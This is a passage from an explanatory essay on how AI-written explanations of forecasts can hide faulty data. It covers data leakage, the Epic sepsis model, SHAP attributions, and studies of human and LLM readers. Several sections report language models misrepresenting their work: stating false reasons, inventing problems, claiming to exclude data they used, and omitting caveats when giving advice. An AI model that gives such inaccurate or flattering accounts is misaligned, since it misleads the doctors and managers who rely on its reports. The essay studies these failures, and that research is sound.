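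*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes the most direct check for leakage, which is to reconstruct the record as it stood at each forecast and freeze it. Developers can also train a model on earlier cases and test it on later ones. If its performance drops sharply, leakage is a likely cause, according to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026). The same guide suggests shuffling the outcomes at random and repeating the whole procedure, which should reduce performance to chance. Shuffling can expose mistakes in the procedure, but it will miss a column that indirectly records the outcome, because it also breaks the link between that column and the outcome.

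Even correctly dated records can give away the outcome a model is meant to forecast. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) notes that progress notes may mention plans for a patient's discharge before the formal discharge. A model that forecasts discharge can pick up these plans and so tell doctors what they have already decided. To address this, the paper applies the lesson of the asthma case by using methods that reveal what a model responds to to audit the inputs, before training as well as after.

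### Inputs unlike the training data

A model usually produces a number even for an input unlike its training data, by extending patterns it learned from other cases. The pneumonia records gave normal heart rates as 0, so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital began to enter the real figures, a healthy pulse of 72 would fall in that gap. Risk was high for the recorded rates on both sides of it, so a model that interpolated between them could treat a normal pulse as dangerous. A similar problem arises when AI weather models forecast record-breaking extremes.

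A hospital can check each new input against the range and typical combinations of values in the training data, as COMPOSER's filter does. Monitoring the number of alerts also helps. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites research on the Epic Sepsis Model during the pandemic. The model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, but the number of alerts differed greatly, so a hospital that tested only the ranking would have missed the difference.

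### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about which patients to label as having sepsis. One of the researchers called Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

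Kamran and colleagues then examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They measured the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. They used orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that doctors had begun to act.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
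| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before doctors had begun to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a patient flagged by an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random. The model's inputs included antibiotic prescriptions, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could raise the score that was supposed to warn her. This is not strictly leakage of future information, because the prescription was already in the record.

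The model's use of such orders probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction. Less is known about a patient early in a stay, which makes any forecast harder. Epic's model lost 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model, so its dependence on doctors' actions may account for less than half of its loss.

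Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in different clinical settings and reported benefits for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors began to act. The new version therefore seems to have largely overcome the old one's main weakness, although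 *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that its inputs still include medication.

False alarms are still common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, and a doctor who moved between them could not tell this from the score alone.

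Patients in this test were labelled as having sepsis only if they eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so the labels left out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order them, which would make the forecasts appear more accurate. This effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

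### Can validation catch the flaws first?

A developer could argue that good validation will catch these known mistakes before anyone writes an explanation. Researchers did find the asthma rule, the leak in the student data and the weakness in Epic's model. Kapoor and Narayanan have also written 21 questions for researchers to answer about their own models. They tried the questions on four flawed papers about forecasting civil wars and concluded that the answers would have exposed every leak they had found.

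Kapoor and Narayanan searched for civil war forecasting papers that tested their models on separate data and shared all their data and code, and found 12. Four of these, all peer-reviewed and published in leading journals, claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression. All four had data leakage. After correction, the complex models' advantage in AUC vanished in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth.

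Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers with leakage or related errors across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list includes only fields where someone looked for errors and found them, so it does not give an overall failure rate. It also covers published research, and flaws may be rarer or more common in forecasts that people use every day.

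Validation is best at catching flaws that make a model perform worse on the test data than on the training data. If both sets contain the same flaw, as with asthma and healthcare costs, the model can still pass. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found a similar problem in models that recommend treatments. Researchers often simplify patient records into regular time steps, and models trained on such records performed badly with the irregular timing of real care. Standard tests could not detect this if the test records had been simplified in the same way.

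Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. Michigan's first results on Epic's model came out three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals had already installed it.

Even excellent validation ends before daily use begins, and feeds can fail or instruments change at any time afterwards. The hospital with five wards might have tested its model thoroughly in March and lost a ward's data in April. To catch that, it would need to count the reporting wards every morning and hold back the forecast and its explanation whenever a ward was missing.

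## What a written explanation reveals about the data

The argument's second premise is that a written explanation usually won't reveal a fault like the hospital's failed data feed, because it draws on the same data as the forecast or is not faithful to the model. Testing this premise requires being clear about what makes an explanation right.

### Three ways of being right

That hospital's forecast fell to 80 admissions because the database held zeros for one ward. Suppose a language model explains, "The forecast is low because the hospital has admitted only 80 patients a day over the past week." This explanation is faithful to the forecasting model, which averages the last seven daily totals, and it matches the database, where all seven totals are 80. But it is wrong about the hospital, which admitted 100 patients every day.

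Explanations can also fail in other ways. "A continuing decline after the holidays" is not faithful, because the forecasting model has no information about holidays. If the language model misread the totals and wrote that admissions had averaged 90, the explanation would be inaccurate about the data. A remark that flu is becoming less common in the city might be true of the world but unrelated to how the forecasting model reached 80.

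A program can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model by comparing it with the model's calculation, and whether it is accurate about the data by comparing it with the database. But to find out whether the database is right that only 80 patients arrived, someone has to look outside it, for instance by phoning the ward. An explanation can therefore pass both checks and still mislead the manager who decides how many nurses to call in.

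### Why a faithful explanation can mislead

The weighted average that SHAP takes, which statisticians call a Shapley value, comes from imagining that the model learns its inputs one at a time, and averaging an input's effect on the forecast over every possible order. In symbols, the attribution for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and f(S) is the model's average forecast given only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

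With two inputs, each fraction is one half. Suppose a model forecasts a household's weekly electricity use from last week's use and the time of year, and gives these (invented) results:

| What the model knows | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 180 kWh |
| Last week's use only | 150 kWh |
| Time of year only | 200 kWh |
| Both inputs | 160 kWh |

If last week's use comes first, it lowers the forecast by 30, from 180 to 150. If it comes second, it lowers the forecast by 40, from 200 to 160. Its attribution is the average, −35. The time of year raises the forecast by 20 if it comes first and by 10 if it comes second, so its attribution is +15. Adding both attributions to the starting value of 180 gives the final forecast: 180 − 35 + 15 = 160.

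Now suppose the household really used 210 kWh last week, but the meter lost half of its readings and recorded 105. Given the correct figure, the same model would have forecast 195 from last week's use alone and 215 from both inputs. The attributions would then have been +15 for last week's use and +20 for the time of year. The fault lowered the forecast by 55 kWh and made last week's use a reason to expect low use instead of high use. It also changed the attribution for the time of year, although that input was correct.

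The explanation "the forecast is below average mainly because you used little electricity last week" would faithfully summarize the faulty scores. The formula has no term for the household's actual use, so calculating it more precisely cannot reveal the lost readings.

A faithful explanation can still expose a flaw if the reader recognises the stated reason as absurd. A householder who had guests all last week might read that her electricity use was low and suspect the meter, but an analyst at the electricity company, who sees thousands of such forecasts, would have no reason to. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, note that attributions can expose leakage, for example when a model's predictions depend on a table's row numbers. But they point out that knowing which inputs matter does not show whether the model has seen many similar cases, so attributions alone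 are a poor guide to whether an input is out-of-distribution.

### The experiment with corrupted electricity data

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether explanations help readers notice bad data. Its readers were two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people. The researchers told the models to judge each forecast as someone with a limited background in machine learning and statistics would. The same two models had written the explanations.

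The researchers returned to the French household whose electricity use they had forecast before. They had each language model write one explanation for each of 60 weekly forecasts, which were off by about 21 kWh on average. The judges then made 2,730 judgements in five experiments and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. They always saw the inputs and attributions, with or without an explanation, so the comparisons measure what the explanations added.

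In the first experiment, the judges guessed whether the forecast's error was below 5%, between 5% and 15%, between 15% and 30%, or larger. In the second, they did the same task but were sometimes given an explanation of a different week's forecast. In the third, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs and asked the judges whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. In the fourth, the judges studied five earlier weeks, with or without explanations, and then guessed the error for a new week without an explanation. In the fifth, they judged whether forecasts were reliable, including some that the researchers had made from corrupted data.

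| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the size of the error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Guess the size of the error (second experiment) | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% with another week's explanation) |
| Predict the effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Guess the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a sound forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
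| Recognise a corrupted forecast as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four experiments was statistically significant, but this does not show that explanations make no difference. In the third experiment, for example, the results are compatible with an explanation multiplying the odds of a right answer by anything from 0.79 to 2.37. The first two experiments gave the judges the same task and information, yet the explanation appeared to lower accuracy in one and raise it in the other, which suggests that differences of this size are noise.

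Guessing the error may have been too hard. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time. The real judges were right less often than that in every condition of the first two experiments. The researchers had told the judges not to fall back on a safe middle answer. If the inputs contain little information about how wrong a forecast will be, even a perfect explanation of them could not help much.

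The judges' confidence rose more consistently than their accuracy. In the second experiment, it averaged 3.81 on a five-point scale without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for another week. The increase with the wrong week's explanation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. The changes are small, but an explanation of another week's forecast should not make anyone more confident about this week's. Psychologists have found that people, too, can respond to reasons without content.

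#### What happened when the data were wrong

To corrupt the data, the researchers replaced the household's consumption figures for the previous seven weeks with very low values for forecasts in the colder months and very high values for forecasts in the warmer months. The values for the most recent week were about 51 kWh and 328 kWh, both outside the original data's range of about 64 to 273 kWh. The researchers then reran the forecasting model and SHAP and had the language models write new explanations, which described correct attributions of false inputs.

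The judges recognised 30% of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one, a statistically significant drop. With explanations, their average confidence in the corrupted forecasts was about 3.9 out of 5, almost the same as for sound forecasts.

The writers had a chance to prevent this. They were told to help a lay reader understand how much confidence to place in the forecast, and they could see the seven past values. They presumably also knew enough to doubt that a home near Paris would use so little electricity in winter. Lukassen and colleagues report that the writers instead presented the misleading attributions as if they made sense.

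Part of the reason may be that the prompt included the forecasting model's average past errors, which were the same every week. In a published example from an uncorrupted week, GPT-4o used these figures to tell the reader, "You can reasonably trust the prediction", with a margin of 25 kWh either way. The forecast was 175 kWh and the household used 208, which was outside that margin. Because these averages don't change, advice based on them will sound just as reassuring in a week when the meter fails.

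The explanations also reduced the share of sound forecasts that the judges rejected, from 5% to 1.7%. The judges therefore seem to have become more willing to call any forecast reliable, rather than worse at telling sound forecasts from corrupted ones. In an equal mix of the two, about 86% of their warnings would have been correct without explanations and 90% with them. But with explanations they would have given far fewer warnings and missed 85% of the corrupted forecasts.

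A very simple program could have done much better than the judges by comparing the most recent week's consumption with past values. That number lay outside the range of the real data in all 60 corrupted cases, so the program would have caught every one. The judges did not have the past values, although they could see that the model's baseline forecast was about 177 kWh. Faults that produce plausible numbers, such as missing data from a hospital ward, would be harder for both the judges and the program to detect.

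#### Would people do the same?

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with people or with newer language models. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the effect would be larger in people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent prose. It could also be smaller, because people sometimes know things about their own home or patient that no prompt contains. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that studies of people using narrative explanations have mostly examined trust and reliance, and few have measured whether people made better decisions.

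The closest evidence from people concerns attributions rather than prose. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite an experiment in which people who saw how a model weighted its inputs were worse at detecting its errors than people who could not see inside it. *XAI-Arena* (2026) found that language models' average ratings of explanations largely followed those of human readers, with a correlation of 0.69. This does not show that language models can stand in for people in the electricity study, which depends on the decisions made after reading an explanation.

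The researchers' earlier study of the same household is another reason not to take a good explanation as a sign of a good forecast. It covered 660 explanations of forecasts for three weeks in which the best forecasting model was off by about 4% and a neural network by about 36%. But when the writers had no attributions, explanations of the best model's forecasts scored only slightly higher than explanations of the neural network's, at 4.39 out of 5 compared with 4.16.

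Explanations of SARIMAX, a traditional statistical method whose workings an analyst can read directly, scored lowest, at 4.10. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that language models may have been trained on more prose about feature attributions than about the coefficients of statistical models, but they did not test this. SARIMAX was more accurate than two of the three other models, and it had the smallest average error of all four over the whole test period, although the best machine-learning model made fewer large errors. Someone who chose a forecasting model by the quality of its explanations could therefore have ended up with a less accurate one.

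### When the text departs from the attributions

In the electricity experiment, the explanations followed the attributions. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested how often language models' explanations do this. They chose 400 people from datasets on credit, employment and education whom a forecasting model had rated as likely to do badly, for instance by defaulting on a loan or failing the bar exam. Five language models then explained each forecast using the person's details and the three most influential attributions.

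GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, was right 71% of the time about whether an input had helped or hurt the person, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest, was right 99% of the time. The models were better at repeating the input values, and each stated at least 90% of them correctly on every dataset.

Most of the mistakes were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods. When a model got the direction of a factor's effect wrong, 86% of the time it presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. In the employment dataset, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 explanations.

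When all three main inputs favoured a student, two of the models sometimes invented a problem, writing "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" about students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini also changed some of the data, telling employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few.

These errors could hide data flaws, because they tend to occur where the attributions are surprising. In the credit dataset, which comes from 1970s Germany, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour, as did having no checking account or no known savings. An analyst should want to know why, but GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases.

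The pneumonia researchers discovered their model's flaw because they noticed that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk. A weak language model explaining a patient's score might write that asthma had raised the risk, which doctors would find sensible, so they would miss the flaw. Better language models largely avoid this mistake, so AI-written explanations are becoming less likely to hide data flaws in this way.

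A designer can also check the text automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each input's rank, direction and value from a draft, compares them with the SHAP results and returns corrections to the writer. This system would catch the reversal about asthma but miss a mistyped blood pressure, because the table it checks against contains the same wrong value.

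### Models that explain their own forecasts

When a language model makes the forecast itself, there may be no attributions to compare its explanation with. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a different test: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer then guesses what the model will answer about another patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

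gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers guess correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9/30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, using five other language models as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that language models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong. For the leading models, the figure was about 7%.

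This is good evidence that such explanations are more than decoration. But the researchers did not plant errors in the records, so their results do not show how often an explanation would point to a wrong reading, or whether a doctor would then check that reading.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) found a less favourable result with Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it 20 simple tasks in which it had to classify points on a plane and state the rule it was using, without writing code. In six tasks both the predictions and the rule matched the pattern in the data, and in ten neither did. In the other four the predictions were largely right but the rule was wrong. Those four are the clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations, because following the stated rule would have led to different predictions.

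The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations contain any useful information, which is a lower standard than stating the correct rule. Their cases also involved familiar details such as age and chest pain, and explaining why a patient seems ill is probably easier than explaining why a point belongs to one arm of a spiral.

A model can also explain something correctly and then fail to use it. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Execution Gap". The researchers used 71 kinds of forecasting task that combine past figures with a written description of the circumstances. In one, the text states that the zeros in the record come from maintenance periods, so forecasters should ignore them. The researchers asked models to explain how the text should affect the forecast and then to make the forecast. They checked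 each explanation against an answer that human reviewers had approved, and counted the forecast as a success if the text reduced its error by at least half.

The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave a correct explanation and a successful forecast in 75% of tasks. Larger models made far fewer mistakes in their explanations than small ones, but they still sometimes explained the effect correctly without improving the forecast enough. The cut-off of 50% is arbitrary, but the pattern held for cut-offs between 30% and 80%. Weak numerical skills do not seem to cause these failures, since the leading models forecast about as well as specialised forecasting software without the text.

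This failure is especially troublesome when the data is flawed. If a model writes that the zeros come from maintenance but still lowers its forecast because of them, a reader will reasonably think that it has dealt with the problem. The explanation is correct about the zeros and their cause, but it does not describe how the model produced the forecast. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) warns of a similar mismatch in business reports, where a model may write that it left out trial accounts although its database query included them. A reader can discover this by checking the query, but not from the explanation alone.

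### Whether language models report bad data

The strongest objection to the premise is that a language model could do more than describe attributions. If it has access to the records, it could report faults in them, and it can process far more records than a busy doctor.

In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models check data for faults without being told to. They planted faults in up to 10% of the rows in tables, then asked ordinary questions, such as the average taxi fare per mile. Some values were missing, and others were placeholders such as 9999, implausible extremes or figures in inconsistent units. Some rows contained contradictions, such as a taxi ride that ended before it began. To answer correctly, the model had to notice and deal with the faults. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could write and run code, answered every question correctly when the tables were clean,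 but its score fell by 59% when they contained faults.

Models have improved much since then, but this weakness has not disappeared. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as search and databases. Each agent did worst when a tool returned data that were out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty without any error message. The best agent overall scored 29 out of 40 on these cases, and the weakest 13. When the researchers asked for India's current population and supplied a figure from the 2011 census, with the year visible, three agents presented it as current. The other two recognized that it was old and used the latest figure instead.

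Models also leave out problems they can recognise. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models six business findings that did not justify a conclusion about cause and effect. In one, employees wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI, but other changes to their workflow might have been responsible. The models named a specific problem of this kind in 92% to 100% of their answers when asked to examine the findings academically, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for advice to use in a management meeting.

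Five of the six advisory prompts asked for a recommendation or a way to justify one. Only one of the 200 answers to these prompts named such a problem. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships". Between 71% and 100% of the answers that had lacked caution now included it, depending on the model.

The experiment shows that models can identify these problems but seldom raise them unless someone asks. It does not show that an academic tone alone makes models careful, because the academic prompt also mentioned causal relationships. A language model explaining a risk score to a doctor is in much the same position as one advising a manager. It might well be able to state that patients with asthma receive more intensive care, and still not mention that this makes a low risk score a bad reason to send such a patient home.

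Asking a language model directly for faults is therefore an obvious improvement, although it works better for some faults than others. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with simple rules at matching records of the same product and at finding products with the wrong brand name. Whether the model was worth using depended strongly on the task. *Data Quality Assessments* (2026) notes that language models can flag missing or unusual text in a record and fill in the values they expect.

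Replacing suspect values can also introduce errors. Given the failed ward's zeros, a language model might substitute the usual 20 admissions a day. That would correct the forecast if the ward was open and taking patients, but if it had closed, the change would make accurate data false and the explanation would wrongly describe a hospital with five busy wards. It is safer to report the zeros and let someone who can phone the ward decide whether to replace them.

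Even agents that repeatedly check their own work can produce wrong results without a warning, according to *Fail Loudly* (2026). The paper proposes a system that stores what the agent saw when it inspected the data and uses ordinary software to test the agent's later steps. In one example, an agent lost a year of data when it combined two tables, although its code ran without an error. The system's record of the inspection revealed the missing year and guided the repair.

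The hospital could do something similar by giving the language model the number of wards that had reported that morning and instructing it to mention any that were missing. The explanation could then begin with the missing ward. A language model that receives only the daily totals and their attributions cannot report the missing ward, however capable it is, because nothing in its prompt distinguishes a failed feed from a quiet week.

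## Why fluent explanations persuade, and when readers see through them

If an explanation seldom mentions a fault in the data, the harm it does depends on how readers respond. A manager who reads that admissions are low because of "a continuing decline after the holidays" might be more willing to staff the hospital for 80 patients than one who sees only the number. The argument's third premise is that readers treat such text as evidence that a forecast is sound. Psychologists have several ideas about why they would, and each points to a different remedy.

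### Why a reason might persuade

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take something in. People are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to read or already familiar, apparently because they mistake the ease for a sign of truth. If fluency persuades readers of forecasts, we would expect them to rely more on a smoothly written explanation than on a clumsy one.

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002 with everyday objects such as zips and flush toilets. Someone who reads an explanation of why a patient is at high risk may feel that she understands the forecast and stop asking questions. If so, explanations in an experiment would make readers more confident but not necessarily more accurate.

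An empty justification has the form of a reason without the content. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. "Because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. The language models that judged electricity forecasts became slightly more confident when shown another week's explanation, a faint version of the same effect. If people read forecasts this way, almost any text would make them rely on a forecast more, though perhaps less so when the stakes are high.

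Readers may also take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. This is often a sensible way to judge people, since those who can give reasons usually know more than those who can't. It works less well for language models, which can write a plausible reason for almost any answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that superficial features of an explanation have more influence on people who lack time or knowledge, and many users of forecasts lack both. Most of the experiments below were not designed to separate the four ideas, but their results fit some of the ideas better than others.

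### Stock forecasts with invented reasons

*The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) describes an experiment with 116 business students in Turkey. (A DSS, or decision support system, is software that gives advice.) Each student looked at 30 charts of what seemed to be weekly stock prices. Each chart came with a forecast of the next price, a range that was supposed to contain it 95% of the time, and an explanation. The students could accept or change the forecast and the range.

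Some explanations were about a line long and others four or five lines. In the confident ones, for example, a new government subsidy was "certainly responsible" for a recent rise, and the price would now drop. In the more cautious ones, the subsidy "may have led to" the rise. There was no subsidy. The researchers had generated the prices artificially and made the forecasts with a standard formula that extends recent levels and trends. Like the remark about the holidays, the explanations described causes that had played no part in the forecasts.

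The length and confidence of the explanations made little difference. Students changed between 41% and 45% of the single-number forecasts in all four groups, and chance could easily explain the variation between groups. They altered the width of the ranges least when the explanation was both long and confident, by 13.7% on average compared with about 16% to 17% in the other groups. The paper's abstract emphasises this result, but its analysis supports neither the hypothesis that longer explanations persuade better nor the hypothesis that more confident ones do. The statistical tests also treated all 3,480 responses as independent, although each student gave 30, so even the effect on the ranges is less certain than it looks.

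The students' opinion of an explanation was a much better guide to whether they changed the forecast. In one class, 47 students rated how useful each explanation was. They changed 55% of the single-number forecasts when they thought the explanation was misleading, 41% when they thought it had no real value and 27% when they thought it was helpful. Gönül and colleagues concluded that informative explanations persuade. But the students may have rated some explanations as helpful because they already agreed with the forecast. A student who already expected the price to fall would probably find an explanation that predicted a fall helpful, and would have no reason to change the forecast.

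Every student in this experiment received explanations, so it could not show whether having one matters. In an earlier study that Gönül and colleagues summarise, explanations made people more likely to accept a forecast and more confident, whether the text described the forecasting technique or discussed what the forecast meant. In *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal later found a similar effect on stated trust. People who lacked trust tended to narrow the forecast ranges, which made the ranges less well calibrated.

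These researchers mostly worried that people would reject good forecasts, so they saw persuasion as a benefit. That concern was probably justified for the forecasts they studied, but they did not test the effect of persuasive explanations when the forecast was made from faulty data.

A good track record also persuades. *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues) found that people gave more weight to advice from a source whose past forecasts had been accurate. Relying on a track record is usually wise, but it fails when a data feed breaks, because the system built its record on sound data.

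### Right answers and wrong answers

If an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them trust it blindly will improve their results. Testing whether explanations help people judge advice therefore requires an AI about as accurate as its users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI answered 65% correctly, and people in a pilot study answered 67%. No program at the time could write reasonable explanations, so the researchers adapted them from a textbook and made up a supporting argument for each wrong answer.

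According to the summary in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), the explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have alone.

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with text from modern language models. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

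| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. Their effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If people responded as they do in the table and Theta was right 90% of the time, adding explanations would raise their accuracy from about 63% to 72%. If Theta was always wrong, explanations would lower it from 22% to 17%. Explanations could therefore help hospital staff for most of the year but mislead them in a week when a ward's data are missing.

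The quality of an explanation gave Kim and colleagues' readers almost no clue about whether the answer was right. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well Theta justified its answers at 5.52 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls the appearance of sense "plausibility" and distinguishes it from "utility", which is whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. The readers may have judged plausibility well, but that did not help them judge utility.

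Explanations of wrong answers also raised people's confidence in their own final answer, from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. The share who said they would probably ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. The illusion of explanatory depth would predict this, although people who have been given a reason also have less left to ask. For data flaws, the drop in questions may be more dangerous than the extra confidence, since a question such as "how many wards is that?" could expose the flaw.

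#### What made people doubt

Links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When people did click, they spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. Careful people may be more likely both to click and to answer correctly, so clicking may not explain the whole difference.

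People also noticed some contradictions. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Across answers with and without sources, people agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent and about 73% when there was no explanation.

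At least some people were reading the content, because contradictions would not have mattered if any text in the form of a reason were enough, as it was at the photocopier. Still, about seven in ten accepted an answer that the accompanying text refuted. Only three questions produced contradictions, so the difference in acceptance may be partly due to the questions themselves.

A forecast made from faulty data will rarely produce this kind of contradiction. The hospital's low admissions totals match its low forecast, so an explanation that reports both will be as consistent as those that readers in Kim and colleagues' study accepted 83% of the time.

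### Whether eloquence is the problem

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, by Laura Marusich and colleagues, describes an experiment that varied how persuasively a language model wrote. The researchers recruited 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Each participant made 20 predictions from a table of facts, such as how long the student studied and how many classes they had failed before. Participants also saw predictions by GPT-4o, which were right about 67% to 76% of the time.

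Some participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that people would rely on the AI more and be less accurate when the text was more persuasive.

Neutral explanations significantly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone. Persuasive explanations had a similar effect, though it narrowly missed significance, and extremely persuasive ones had a weaker effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups. People who read the extreme version took much longer to answer, and Marusich and colleagues suggest that these readers may not have found it convincing.

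More reliance with the same accuracy may sound harmless, but it can hide a loss on the cases where the AI is wrong. Let a be the share of predictions the AI gets right. Let r be the increase in how often people follow right predictions and w the increase in how often they follow wrong ones. When there are only two possible answers:

change in accuracy = a × r − (1 − a) × w

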